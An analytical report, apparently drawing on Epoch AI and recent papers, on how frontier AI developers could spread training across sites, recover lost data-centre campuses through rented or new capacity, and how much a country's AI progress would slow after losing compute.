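Epoch AI thinks a developer that can choose will still prefer one campus. A run over many sites needs more complicated software for scheduling, synchronisation and saving progress, and every long-distance link is one more thing that can fail. The developer also has to deal with several sets of permits and regulators, and find skilled workers in each place. The fibre may be cheap, but getting permission to lay it across state lines takes effort. Research could also change direction. Any training method that works across distant sites also works on a single campus, but a future method that needs heavier communication might work only on the campus.

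Electricity is the main reason to spread training across several sites. Utilities hesitate to sign multi-gigawatt contracts with one AI company, partly because the company might fail and leave them with power lines that nobody needs. In the United States, requests to connect 200 megawatts or more have taken over 55 months to process, and even the strongest transmission corridors carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances. Smaller sites can use existing grid capacity. One study that Epoch AI cites found room for 76 gigawatts of new data centres if they cut their consumption for about 22 hours a year.

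Epoch AI therefore expects developers to get as much power as they can at each site, and to link sites when one can't supply enough. For projects above 10 gigawatts, it expects networks of sites that range from hundreds of megawatts to a few gigawatts each. This would disperse compute much less than a plan designed for security would. If a 10-gigawatt run were split equally across four sites, losing any one of them would still remove a quarter of its chips.

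### What companies have trained across sites

Google has the longest public record. According to *multicluster training*, a page of engineering notes, it joins "superpods", blocks of thousands of its own chips, within and across data centres, and keeps a copy of the model in each block. The blocks synchronise at every step, as in Epoch AI's design. Google used this approach for Gemini 2.5, one of its leading models in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run occupied two to four buildings and drew about 40 megawatts, though it could have drawn anywhere from 20 to 200. The run shows that a frontier developer trusts data parallelism between buildings. But the buildings were close together, perhaps all on one campus, so it does not show that the model would have survived the loss of a campus.

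Nvidia tested a much longer distance in May 2025, when it trained a model with 340 billion parameters between two data centres 1,000 km apart. That is large for a test, but Epoch AI's hypothetical model is about 200 times larger and would be trained across 23 sites.

Microsoft is designing its Fairwater data centres to train models together over long distances. The company is connecting these data centres, which include large sites in Wisconsin and near Atlanta, through a private network. Epoch AI quotes its aim as "large-scale distributed training across multiple, geographically diverse Azure regions", Azure being Microsoft's cloud service. Mark Russinovich, a senior Microsoft engineer, has called training across data centres inevitable at the scale that models are reaching, and thinks it may sometimes be the only feasible way. These statements are evidence of Microsoft's plans, but they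 do not establish that it or OpenAI has trained a frontier model across distant regions.

### Checkpoints and broken chips

Splitting a training run between sites does not by itself protect it. In ordinary data parallelism, every site has to send its gradient before any site can take the next step, so a run spread over ten sites depends on all ten. If one stops sending gradients, the other nine cannot continue.

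Engineers already have ways to handle this, because chips often fail. The oldest is the checkpoint, a saved copy of the model in mid-training. It contains the parameters and the optimiser state, which is the set of running averages that the software uses to decide how far to move each parameter. A checkpoint is therefore about three times as large as the parameters alone. After a failure, the run goes back to the last checkpoint and repeats the work done since. A developer that saves a checkpoint every three hours loses at most three hours of work, if it still has the file.

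To protect a training run against the loss of a whole site, a copy of the checkpoint must be kept at another site. A checkpoint of a 2-trillion-parameter model, at 16 bits per number, would be about 12 terabytes. Sending it would take a little over five hours on a link of 5 gigabits a second, or a few seconds on the much faster network that such a model needs for ordinary synchronisation. If the run is split by data parallelism, every surviving site already has an up-to-date copy of the model.

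A newer technique, elastic training, lets a training run drop a failed group of chips and continue with the rest. Google used a version of it for Gemini 2.5, and *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) applies a related method to very large clusters. The whole system still has to pause while the software detects the fault and rearranges the work, and these pauses add up in a big enough cluster.

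### Synchronising less often

A different line of research, on training over slow networks, found a way to avoid the pauses. Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in *DiLoCo* (2023), short for "distributed low-communication". Each site starts from the same copy of the model and trains it alone for many steps on its own share of the data. They tried intervals of 50 to 2,000 steps between exchanges and settled on 500. At the pace of Epoch AI's design, the sites would exchange data every 40 minutes instead of every five seconds.

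After 500 steps the copies have drifted apart, and the sites have to reconcile them. Let *θ* be the shared model at the start of the interval and *θ*₁, *θ*₂ and so on up to *θ*ₘ the versions at the *m* sites by the end. The average change is

Δ = [(*θ* − *θ*₁) + (*θ* − *θ*₂) + … + (*θ* − *θ*ₘ)] / *m*.

If a parameter started at 1.00 and ended at 1.06 on one site and 1.02 on another, Δ is −0.04, and subtracting it would give the plain average, 1.04. DiLoCo instead treats Δ as if it were a gradient and feeds it to a second, "outer" optimiser. This optimiser has momentum, so each adjustment partly continues in the direction of earlier ones, and it produces much better models than plain averaging does. The sites do not exchange their own optimiser states. In the DiLoCo experiments, doing so tripled the traffic and helped very little.

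The original experiments used models of 60 to 400 million parameters, which were small even then. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) found that the method's performance improves predictably as models grow. By late 2025, researchers had used versions of it on models of up to 10 billion parameters, with as little as one five-hundredth of the usual communication, according to *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025). However, the version tested in that paper produced worse models than ordinary data parallelism.

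DiLoCo reduced the traffic, but the sites still had to wait for one another at the end of each interval. In April 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, by Google researchers Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, introduced a method that removes this wait. It divides the chips into independent groups, called "learners", each with its own copy of the model. A central program, the syncer, collects their updates and maintains the shared model.

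The method divides the model into 24 fragments and synchronises one at every step, which spreads the traffic evenly. To synchronise a fragment, the syncer needs updates from only a minimum number of learners, which was one in most of the experiments. It waits briefly for others if there is time, then combines the updates it has, giving more weight to learners that have processed more text. The learners keep training while this happens.

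If a learner fails, the syncer gives it a weight of zero and the others keep training. When the learner comes back after a long absence, it copies the parameters and optimiser state from a healthy learner. It stores updates that arrive during copying and applies them afterwards. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that training continued when the team deliberately removed entire learners in tests, and that those learners later rejoined. Checkpoints remain the fallback for failures too severe for this procedure.

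In simulations of training across eight data centres, Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84 gigabits a second of bandwidth, compared with 198 for ordinary data parallelism. The team also trained a real model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, using links of only 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which is close to what existing connections between data centres can supply. Training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional synchronisation on those links.

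To test how well training tolerates failures, Douillard and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, so that a chip failed somewhere in the cluster every 26 seconds. They measured "goodput", the share of the cluster's time spent on useful training steps. Goodput was 27% with ordinary data parallelism and 58% when elastic training was added. With Decoupled DiLoCo, it was 88% with eight learners and 93% with sixteen. The resulting models were about as good as those from ordinary training without failures. On a set of text benchmarks, a model with 5 billion parameters scored 69.8 after training with eight learners and frequent failures, compared with 70.1 after ordinary training with no failures.

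After a further round of training to turn the models into assistants, their scores differed more. On a difficult test of general knowledge, the model from ordinary pretraining scored 21.4 and the one trained through simulated failures scored 18.3. On a mathematics test, the model trained through simulated failures did better, scoring 28.7 against 23.8. The quality of small models also fell slightly with sixteen learners.

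A more serious reservation is that the model was small. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training the 5-billion-parameter model took about 3 × 10^22 operations, roughly 1/3,000 of the 10^26 in Kaplan's figure. Methods that work on small models often fail on large ones, although in the evidence so far, the gap between DiLoCo and ordinary training shrinks as models grow. The goodput figures also cover only a stream of small breakdowns after which the chips come back, not the permanent loss of a tenth of the chips.

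Two other results are more relevant to recovering from such a loss. Douillard and colleagues trained one model on two generations of Google chips, some much slower than others, and it matched a model trained with full synchronisation. They also tested adding spare chips that were available only part of the time. When these doubled the number of learners, Decoupled DiLoCo finished in 75% of the original time, whereas ordinary data parallelism gained nothing because adding the chips to the run took so long. A developer with this kind of software could use replacement chips of another type, in another region, as they became free.

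### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites than pretraining because most of its computing does not involve gradients. The model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and a central group of chips adjusts the parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, so a site needs only a recent copy of the model and a list of problems, which it can work through without communicating with other sites.

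A site that generates attempts sends back little data. A billion tokens of attempts is about 4 gigabytes of text, while a single gradient for a model with 2 trillion parameters is about 4,000 gigabytes. The site receives much more data than it sends, because it needs updated copies of the model throughout training. At 5 gigabits a second, a copy of this size would take nearly two hours to arrive. The attempts would then come from a slightly outdated version of the model. The training method still works with such a delay, up to a point, and a faster link would shorten it. Epoch AI cites Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 as an example of this kind of decentralised training. It expects a real 10-gigawatt project to spend much of its compute on such attempts and on synthetic data, both of which are easier to divide among sites than the pure pretraining run it considered.

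If a site that produces attempts goes offline, attempts arrive more slowly, but the developer loses no part of the model. The chips that adjust the parameters matter more. They still need fast connections to one another, or one of the methods for training across distant sites, but they are only some of the chips used.

Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning. According to 机器之心, Kaplan compared three OpenAI models that were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining: GPT-4o, o1 and o3. They scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores also rose from 130 to 140.5 over three versions of Claude Sonnet with no measurable improvement in pretraining. Kaplan used these figures to show that a measure of pretraining misses the gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan also objected that a limit on pretraining alone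 would push developers towards smaller base models and heavier reinforcement learning. A standing threat to the largest pretraining sites could well have the same effect, which would shift more of the work to the stage that is easiest to disperse.

### Losing one site out of ten

Suppose a developer plans a 100-day run on ten equal sites and loses one at the end of day 40. Sixty days of work remain, and the nine surviving sites together do nine tenths as much each day as all ten did. The remaining work takes 60 ÷ 0.9 days, or about 67, so the run finishes almost a week late. Restarting the run adds to the delay, which might mean some hours with an ordinary checkpoint and close to nothing with Decoupled DiLoCo.

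If a run has *D* days of work left and loses a fraction *f* of its chips, it finishes *D* × *f* / (1 − *f*) days late, plus the time needed to restart. The table applies this to runs split across different numbers of equal sites that each lose one site on day 40.

| Sites in the run | Time for the remaining 60 days of work | Delay to the run, without the restart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The run stops | Until the developer finds other chips |
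| 2 | 120 days | 60 days |
| 4 | 80 days | 20 days |
| 10 | 67 days | 7 days |
| 23 | 63 days | 3 days |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few sites. Going from two sites to four shortens the delay from losing one site by 40 days, while going from ten to 23 shortens it by only four. An earlier loss causes a longer delay. The ten-site run would finish ten days late if it lost one site on day 10, but only about one day late if the loss came on day 90. The delay also grows faster than the number of sites lost. Losing three of the ten sites on day 40 would delay the run by about 26 days, and losing five would delay it by 60.

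These figures assume that the developer has no chips in reserve, that the remaining sites can still communicate with one another, and that the run can continue with slightly smaller batches, as it did in Google's tests. A developer that could move another tenth of its chips from other work would lose only the time needed to restart.

A run on ten sites is also exposed to accidents at all ten. If every site has the same small chance of a disaster, the ten-site run will suffer about ten times as many as a one-site run, each delaying it by about a week. If accidents were the only threat, spreading the run would reduce the average delay only if a one-site run needed more than about 67 days to find new chips. But an attacker who can disable just one site would delay the ten-site run by about a week, and the one-site run for as long as it takes to find an equal number of chips elsewhere.

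## If a campus were lost, how soon could its work resume?

A developer that loses a campus can move the work to chips already running elsewhere or build new capacity. Moving is faster: in 2026 Anthropic took over a whole site of 276,000 H100e within about a month of announcing the deal, whereas a new gigawatt campus takes from one to several years to build. But most existing chips are already in use, so moving the work usually displaces someone else's.

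### Taking chips back from customers

The quickest replacement chips are those the developer already uses to serve its customers. A developer can easily ration that service, as Anthropic did in the spring of 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that first-quarter revenue and usage had grown at an annual rate of 80-fold, when the company had planned for tenfold (Axios, *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic responded in part by making anything subscribers did between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time use up more of their allowance (Alderson, *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, 2026). On 6 May it lifted this restriction for its coding product and doubled some other limits (Anthropic, *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, 2026). These changes took effect the same day, and a developer can tighten such limits just as quickly.

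If a developer splits its compute evenly between research and customers, as OpenAI roughly did in 2025, and loses a fifth of the total, all from research, its research compute falls by two fifths. It can make up the loss by moving two fifths of the chips that serve customers to research.

This would be expensive. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters story based on the company's draft prospectus, reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over a decade. About 80% of that is either owed whether or not the company uses the capacity or cannot be cancelled. Revenue would fall while most of the bills remained due, although the company might not owe rent on a building that no longer worked. The computing that cloud companies use to run inference on their own machines is also unavailable. Epoch AI estimates that counting it would add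 roughly a quarter to OpenAI's compute and to Anthropic's.

### How Anthropic moved into a rival's data centre

Colossus 1, the older of SpaceXAI's Memphis sites, is the best evidence that work can move into another company's building. Anthropic announced on 6 May 2026 that it would be able to use the entire site "within the month", and Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* assumes that Anthropic began using it at the beginning of June. The site added compute equal to nearly a quarter of all that Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

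The deal also included part of Colossus 2 and cost $1.25 billion a month in total, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The companies soon enlarged the deal, and by October Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered everything in December, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026), which compares the two companies' filings. If the price per chip has stayed about the same, Anthropic will have gained two and a half times the original capacity within seven months of the first announcement.

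The conditions were unusually favourable. Anthropic already used Nvidia chips, alongside Google's and Amazon's, so its software worked on the hardware in Memphis. SpaceX was training its next model at Colossus 2, according to its stock market filing (quoted in Willison, 2026), and was willing to rent out the older site. Anthropic said the new capacity would directly benefit its subscribers. The work of serving subscribers is easy to move because each copy of a model needs only a small group of chips and does not have to communicate with the other copies. The rental therefore shows that a developer can move inference within weeks. It is weaker evidence about pretraining, though the new capacity for customers may have freed other chips for research.

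SpaceX had a much harder time with the same building. Citing Bloomberg, Constantin (2026) reports in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that the company had planned to train its most advanced models on Colossus 1 together with two newer campuses more than 10 miles away, but signals between the sites took too long. Light crosses 10 miles of fibre in less than a ten-thousandth of a second, and Nvidia has trained a model across 1,000 km, so distance alone can hardly have been the problem. A fuller summary of the Bloomberg story, 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (2026), points to ageing network equipment and a mixture of chips. Colossus 1 contains several generations of Nvidia hardware, and when all the chips in a job have to finish each step together, the newer ones wait for the older ones. SpaceX decided it would gain more from renting out the site than from fixing it.

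After a sudden loss, a developer would probably be offered buildings like this one, which weren't designed to work with the developer's remaining sites. It would do best to run a separate job in each building, unless methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo are shown to work on frontier models.

### Why spare chips are hard to find

The five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. The rest came to more than 8 million H100e, about 17 times as much as the largest campus held at the time. Very little seems to have been idle. Epoch AI describes supply as tight in 2026, with hourly prices for AI chips up by about 30%. SpaceX told the US securities regulator in June that if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because of the shortage. Owners who can find customers so easily are unlikely to keep a building empty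 for emergencies.

A rich developer that loses a campus can still outbid other users for compute. Anthropic buys compute on short contracts at higher prices when demand exceeds its long-term supply. Its amended prospectus put these purchases at $5.0 billion for one quarter, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), so there is a large market for compute at short notice. But outbidding others does not replace the chips the country has lost. It shifts the shortage to start-ups, advertising systems or other users, which may be enough to protect frontier AI work. This protection will be weaker if the leading developers come to use most of the country's compute, because other users would then have less to give up.

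Existing contracts would slow the bidding for chips. Either side can end the two agreements between SpaceX and Anthropic on 90 days' notice, but notice can't be given before January 2027 on the first or March 2027 on the second. Another developer that wanted those chips would have to wait until at least April 2027, unless Anthropic agreed to give them up sooner. After that, Anthropic could lose them, because Musk has said that SpaceX might need to take the compute back if supply became extremely tight. The loss of a major campus could cause such a shortage, and a developer that had moved its work to a rival's site might then be told to leave.

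Chip type also limits where a developer could move its work, because software written for Nvidia's chips needs adapting before it runs well on Google's or Amazon's. Anthropic uses all three, so it can bid for almost any large block of capacity. A developer that has used only one would have fewer places to go or would need time to rework its code. Much of the world's compute is also probably in sites too small for a large pretraining run, but a developer could move experiments and much of its reinforcement learning to those sites and keep its best-connected clusters for pretraining.

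Security also limits where work can resume. To train or run a model in a new building, the developer has to copy it there, and anyone who steals that copy has the product of the whole programme. Anthropic limits its foreign expansion to democratic countries with suitable laws, and to places where it expects hardware, networks and buildings to be secure. It also has customers in finance, healthcare and government who need their data handled within their own region, which limits where it can move their work. These restrictions could exclude a good deal of capacity in an emergency, particularly abroad. Commercial rivalry seems to be less of an obstacle. Anthropic rents from SpaceX, and it warns investors in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft also supply its compute while developing competing models.

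### What governments could order

A government could try to move the developer to the front of the queue. In the United States, the main tool for this is the Defense Production Act of 1950. Title I of the act lets the president require companies to put national defence contracts ahead of their other work, and allocate materials, services and facilities. Congress has to renew these powers every few years. While they are in force, a president might use them to make a cloud company put the developer that lost its campus ahead of other customers.

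The Act's best-known use for AI compute was a 2023 order by President Biden that made companies tell the government about their largest training runs and computing clusters. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The order required only reports and did not reassign chips, so we can learn little from it about how quickly a reallocation would work or how hard the displaced customers would fight it in court.

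*Data Centers at Risk*, from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, proposes that the US government designate the most important clusters in advance as "National Compute Nodes" and give them priority for electrical equipment, fibre routes and power. It also proposes extending Defense Production Act authorities to materials such as copper and the steel used in transformers. These measures would do more to speed up rebuilding than to help a developer find replacement chips right away.

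Military demand would complicate any reallocation of computing. The Foreign Policy Research Institute points out that the Pentagon's cloud programmes rely on the same commercial servers and power as industry. If a campus were lost in a military crisis, the government might want more commercial computing for itself, and an emergency order could either supply chips to frontier research or take them from it.

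China's government has more direct means of reassigning compute. It already steers where data centres are built and is connecting them through state-backed networks, and the National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets it requisition civilian property and facilities. The Foreign Policy Research Institute contrasts America's reliance on the market with China's treatment of computing as national defence infrastructure, though it gives no example of Beijing taking AI chips from one company for another. Beijing could probably reassign compute with less argument than Washington, but it would have much less to reassign, and its mixture of Nvidia, smuggled and domestic chips would be harder to combine.

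### Building a replacement

If a developer cannot find enough existing chips, it has to build new capacity. Published construction times vary widely, partly because analysts define the start and end of construction differently. The table draws on Epoch AI's records and two other studies. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) compares the economics of data centres in ten countries. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) uses permits and satellite images to explain why projects run late.

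| Project and period | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, start of construction to first large cluster | 100,000 H100e | 4 months |
| Colossus 1, start of construction to full size | 276,000 H100e | 15 months |
| A first-time developer's site in New Jersey, announcement to completion | 50 megawatts | 10–11 months (target: 4) |
| Abilene, first phase | 147 megawatts | 13 months |
| Representative US project, approval to first operation | 100 megawatts | 24 months |
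| US gigawatt campuses, start of construction to one gigawatt | 1 gigawatt | 1–3.6 years |
| A new US project, purchase of land to delivery | Various | Can exceed 4 years |

xAI built Colossus 1 exceptionally quickly, partly because it used a former appliance factory instead of erecting a new building. The range for gigawatt campuses comes from Epoch AI's first dataset. It covers the time from the start of work, as shown by land clearing, other visible activity or a permit, until the whole site can draw a gigawatt. No campus had reached that point when Epoch AI first published its data in late 2025, so the range depended on forecasts. Some of the forecast dates, including the one for Meta's Prometheus, have since slipped. The fastest builders might manage it in a year, but two years or more is a safer guess for the rest.

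Most other countries take longer to build. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the time from approval to first operation at 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These times exclude early planning, and a 100-megawatt site would need about another year after that to reach full capacity.

A replacement would also cost tens of billions of dollars. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 cost $12.9 billion for 340 megawatts of computing equipment, or $38 billion per gigawatt, and puts a hypothetical 10-gigawatt project at about $24 billion per gigawatt. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that a draft of the filing gave a much lower figure of $2.7 million per megawatt for the first two clusters at Colossus 2. That is about a fourteenth of the cost at Colossus 1, so it almost certainly leaves out the chips. Phillips-Robins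 and colleagues cite estimates that chips and other computing equipment account for 70 to 80% of the capital cost of a modern AI data centre.

The developer would have good reason to pay to resume work quickly. In the Phillips-Robins model, a 100-megawatt site earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, so a one-gigawatt site would earn about $2 billion a month. A one-year delay costs the 100-megawatt site $543 million over its life, which is more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled.

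But money cannot shorten every step, and getting power takes much longer than installing chips. In the spring of 2025, CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, needed about three months after receiving hardware to start earning money from it, and by the end of that year it needed only weeks. In contrast, developers of new American power plants in 2024 typically waited 30 months for permission to connect to the grid and another 35 months to start commercial operation. Buyers of large transformers in North America waited a year before the pandemic, but now wait more than two years on average and sometimes five.

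Many data centre developers are therefore planning their own power plants. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas power dedicated to American data centres, enough for 65% of the country's homes. But developers can also wait several years for gas turbines. Oracle told investors to expect a New Mexico campus in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect it in 2029. The builders could not get permits for on-site turbines in time, so they switched to fuel cells, which still needed gas from a pipeline that had not been approved.

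After an attack, a government could waive permits and send scarce equipment to the most urgent site first. The developer would probably still own the land, which would save some of the early work. But builders might have to work during a war. After the 2026 strikes on data centres in the Gulf, one estimate put war insurance at $5 million for $100 million of cover, a nineteenfold rise. For a prolonged conflict, Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that construction takes a year longer and that everything except the computing equipment costs 20% more. They call these scenarios highly uncertain, but peacetime building schedules may be too optimistic.

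### The value of unfinished sites

A developer that lost a campus in late 2026 would already have others under construction. At a site due to open in three months, builders would have dealt with the permits, the power supply and the long waits for equipment. The developer could move the displaced work there as soon as the site opened.

Projects this far along are fairly dependable. Knuhtsen and colleagues find that most delays and cancellations affect projects that exist mainly as announcements, often without equipment on order. Their forecast of how much the largest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% over six months. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells these forecasts, so it has an interest in defending them. Still, the distinction between announced and half-built sites is sensible, and it matters more for recovery than the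 length of the official pipeline.

A simple calculation shows how much planned growth can help. Suppose that a developer's compute grows by a factor of *g* each year and that it loses a fraction *f* of what it has today. If every new site still opens on time, its compute after *t* years will be *gᵗ* − *f* times today's level. It returns to today's level when *gᵗ* = 1 + *f*, so

*t* = ln(1 + *f*) / ln *g*.

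OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and the world's compute has recently grown 2.6-fold a year. The table uses these rates, on the assumption that US compute grows as fast as the world's.

| Loss | Yearly growth | Time to regain the old level | Shortfall after a year, as a share of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of US compute (about Colossus 2's share) | 2.6 times | 19 days | 2% |
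| 20% of a developer's compute | 4 times | 7 weeks | 5% |
| 40% of a developer's compute | 4 times | 3 months | 10% |
| 90% of a developer's compute | 4 times | 5½ months | 23% |

A developer that regains its old level of compute is still behind where it would have been. The developer that lost 40% had expected to have 40% more compute by then, and it will have done less research in the meantime. But as its compute grows, the gap shrinks as a share of the total, even if the developer never replaces the lost campus.

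The calculation is optimistic in some ways. A large campus is often where the developer planned to expand next, so losing it would mean losing that growth too. SpaceXAI, for example, expects Colossus 2 to keep growing into 2027. And if growth slowed to a doubling each year, the developer that lost 40% would need almost six months to return to its old level instead of three. The formula also assumes smooth growth, but capacity arrives a building at a time, so the actual wait could be longer or shorter.

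New chips are less of an obstacle than they might appear. By the estimates above, the world's operating compute rose by about 24 million H100e between the end of 2025 and late 2026. At that rate, the world adds capacity equal to Colossus 2 about every three weeks. Nearly all of it already has a buyer, so the developer would again have to ask other companies, or a government, for priority.

### Buildings that fail together

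Moving work to another building helps only if that building is still running. Cloud companies plan for this by grouping their data centres into regions, each covering one area, and dividing each region into availability zones that are supposed to fail independently. If a customer keeps copies of a service in two zones, the service should survive the loss of either.

On 20 October 2025 this arrangement failed many customers of Amazon's cloud service. A fault in northern Virginia disrupted banks, logistics companies and government offices. The Foreign Policy Research Institute reports more than 6.5 million "website outages", though these were probably user complaints rather than separate websites. Amazon traced the fault to an error in the automated system that managed the network addresses of one of its database services. Other services across the region depended on that database service,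 so customers had problems in every zone even though the buildings were intact. Amazon restored most services within a day because it didn't have to replace any equipment.

Even a small chance of a shared failure makes losing two sites at once much more likely. If two sites are each out of action 2% of the time and their failures are independent, both are down together 0.04% of the time. If a quarter of each site's downtime comes from a shared cause, both are down about 0.5% of the time, or 13 times as often. A developer that treated the sites as independent would badly overestimate its chance of having somewhere to move its work when one failed.

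Sites hundreds of kilometres apart can also depend on the same electricity grid, and a grid failure can spread widely, as it did in February 2021, when a winter storm left millions of people in Texas without electricity. Fifteen of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database are in Texas. Power plants built for individual data centres would make some sites less dependent on the grid, but most of the planned plants burn gas, so those sites would depend on the gas network instead.

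Shared suppliers are more likely to slow the recovery than to cause the original failure. Core Scientific, which builds data centres for CoreWeave, had to redesign a Texas campus because of problems with Nvidia's GB200 systems. Knuhtsen and colleagues say these problems were well known among other specialist AI cloud companies. Several builders can therefore fall behind for the same reason, even if their sites are in different states and have different owners.

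Such links are hard to see on a map, so the Foreign Policy Research Institute wants American military commands to rehearse the failure of data centres or a regional grid, including the switch to backup computing. AI developers could run similar drills by taking a site offline for a day and recording which work stops elsewhere.

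## How much of a country's compute would have to be lost to slow its frontier?

A country that lost half of its AI compute would need less than twice as long to reach the next level of capability, because researchers would give up their least promising experiments first and chips already on order would soon fill part of the gap. On one plausible set of assumptions, the loss would delay the country by about three months if new chips kept arriving on schedule, and by closer to seven if its compute had to grow again from the half that survived. Both figures depend on how much compute speeds up research, and the evidence on that is poor.

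### Research elasticity

Research elasticity measures how strongly the pace of AI research responds to compute. At an elasticity of one, a programme with half the compute works at half the pace. At an elasticity of one half, the pace is proportional to the square root of compute, so a programme with half the compute works at 71% of the pace, and doubling the pace takes four times the compute.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes one half. Gan is an economist who studies how long two rival countries could keep to an agreement to pause frontier AI, and needs a formula for how fast a country could advance if it broke the agreement. In the formula, capability *F* rises at the rate

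d*F*/d*t* = *φ*(*F*) × (*xK*)^*ε*,

where *K* is the developer's compute, *x* is the share of it that goes to capability research, *ε* is the research elasticity, and *φ*(*F*) is the productivity of research, which rises as better models help with the work. Gan has compute doubling every six months, so at an elasticity of one half the research capacity (*xK*)^*ε* doubles every year.

Gan assumes the elasticity of one half rather than estimating it. The closest thing to an estimate is Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI, which *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses in an appendix. The calculation gives researchers' labour a weight of about 0.67 in producing better algorithms and compute a weight of about 0.33. If the pace of research is proportional to that combined input, its elasticity with respect to compute alone is about a third.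 One half is a reasonable round number, but a third would be equally defensible.

China's experience is weak evidence that the elasticity is below one. In written testimony for a congressional hearing in April, Kyle Chan describes Chinese AI laboratories, especially start-ups, as short of compute. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies plan to spend $650 billion this year. Chan argues that the United States would have a decisive advantage if compute were all that mattered. But Chinese developers are followers and can learn from what the leaders have already done, so their progress on little compute is weaker evidence of how a leader would fare after losing some of its own.

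### When compute grows more slowly

Whitfill and colleagues ask what would happen if compute kept growing, but more slowly. They measure progress by time horizon, a metric from the research organisation METR. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a human would take, that it completes with 50% reliability. Time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while compute also grew exponentially.

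In their model, time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute *C* multiplied by a factor *A* for the quality of the algorithms. Algorithms improve according to a standard equation from the economics of innovation,

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*,

where *E* is the compute for experiments. The exponent *λ* plays the same role as Gan's elasticity, and *β* sets how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. If *E* grows steadily, the growth rate of *A* soon settles at *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of *E*. Training compute and algorithms then both grow in proportion to research compute, and so does their product. Since time horizon and compute have both grown at steady rates, Whitfill and colleagues conclude that the growth rate of one is proportional to the growth rate of the other. Halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of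 time horizon, so the horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of this theory on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute, so if the theory is right, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line. A single slope for all 30 data points accounted for 91% of the variation within the groups, and 95% after a correction for how the developers had scaled the training data. The line flattens somewhat at the top. The researchers also had to infer most of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and they do not consider the result decisive.

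A bigger gap is that the test covers only how training compute affects a finished model. A country that lost compute would suffer mainly because it could run fewer experiments, and comparing models with the same algorithms cannot show how experiments improve algorithms. The conclusion about growth rates also doesn't help to choose between an elasticity of a third and one of a half, because that conclusion depends on the ratio *λ*/*β* and would hold for either.

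The model also leaves out researchers' labour. When Whitfill and colleagues include it, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth slows the growth of time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

Even a gradual slowdown in compute growth could cause long delays. One forecast uses OpenAI's own projections, in which its compute grows more slowly from about 2028, and predicts that AI will manage month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the forecast delay is seven years. More distant milestones slip further because the slower growth has longer to take effect. A one-off loss differs because compute can return to its old growth rate afterwards.

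### A worked example

The table shows an original illustrative calculation, not a published forecast. It uses Gan's elasticity of one half and assumes that compute would otherwise grow 3.3-fold a year, Epoch AI's estimate of worldwide growth since 2022. It also assumes that the country loses part of its compute in one day and that every kind of AI work bears an equal share of the loss.

| Share of compute lost | Research pace just after the loss, relative to normal | Total delay if new chips keep arriving as planned | Time by which compute stays behind if growth restarts from the smaller base |
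|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 98% | 0.15 months | 0.3 months |
| 15% | 92% | 0.8 months | 1.6 months |
| 50% | 71% | 2.7 months | 7 months |
| 90% | 32% | 5.3 months | 23 months |

The largest American site holds about 5% of the country's compute, so losing it would fall between the first two rows. To be delayed by a month, the country would have to lose about a fifth of its compute if replacement continued, or a tenth if it had to regrow from the smaller base.

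For the derivation, call the country's compute on the day of the loss 1 and the lost fraction *f*. Without the loss, the country would have 3.3^*t* after *t* years. If all the planned chips still arrive and go into service on time, it has 3.3^*t* − *f* instead. Research then runs at a fraction *r* of the pace planned for that date:

*r*(*t*) = √(1 − *f* / 3.3^*t*).

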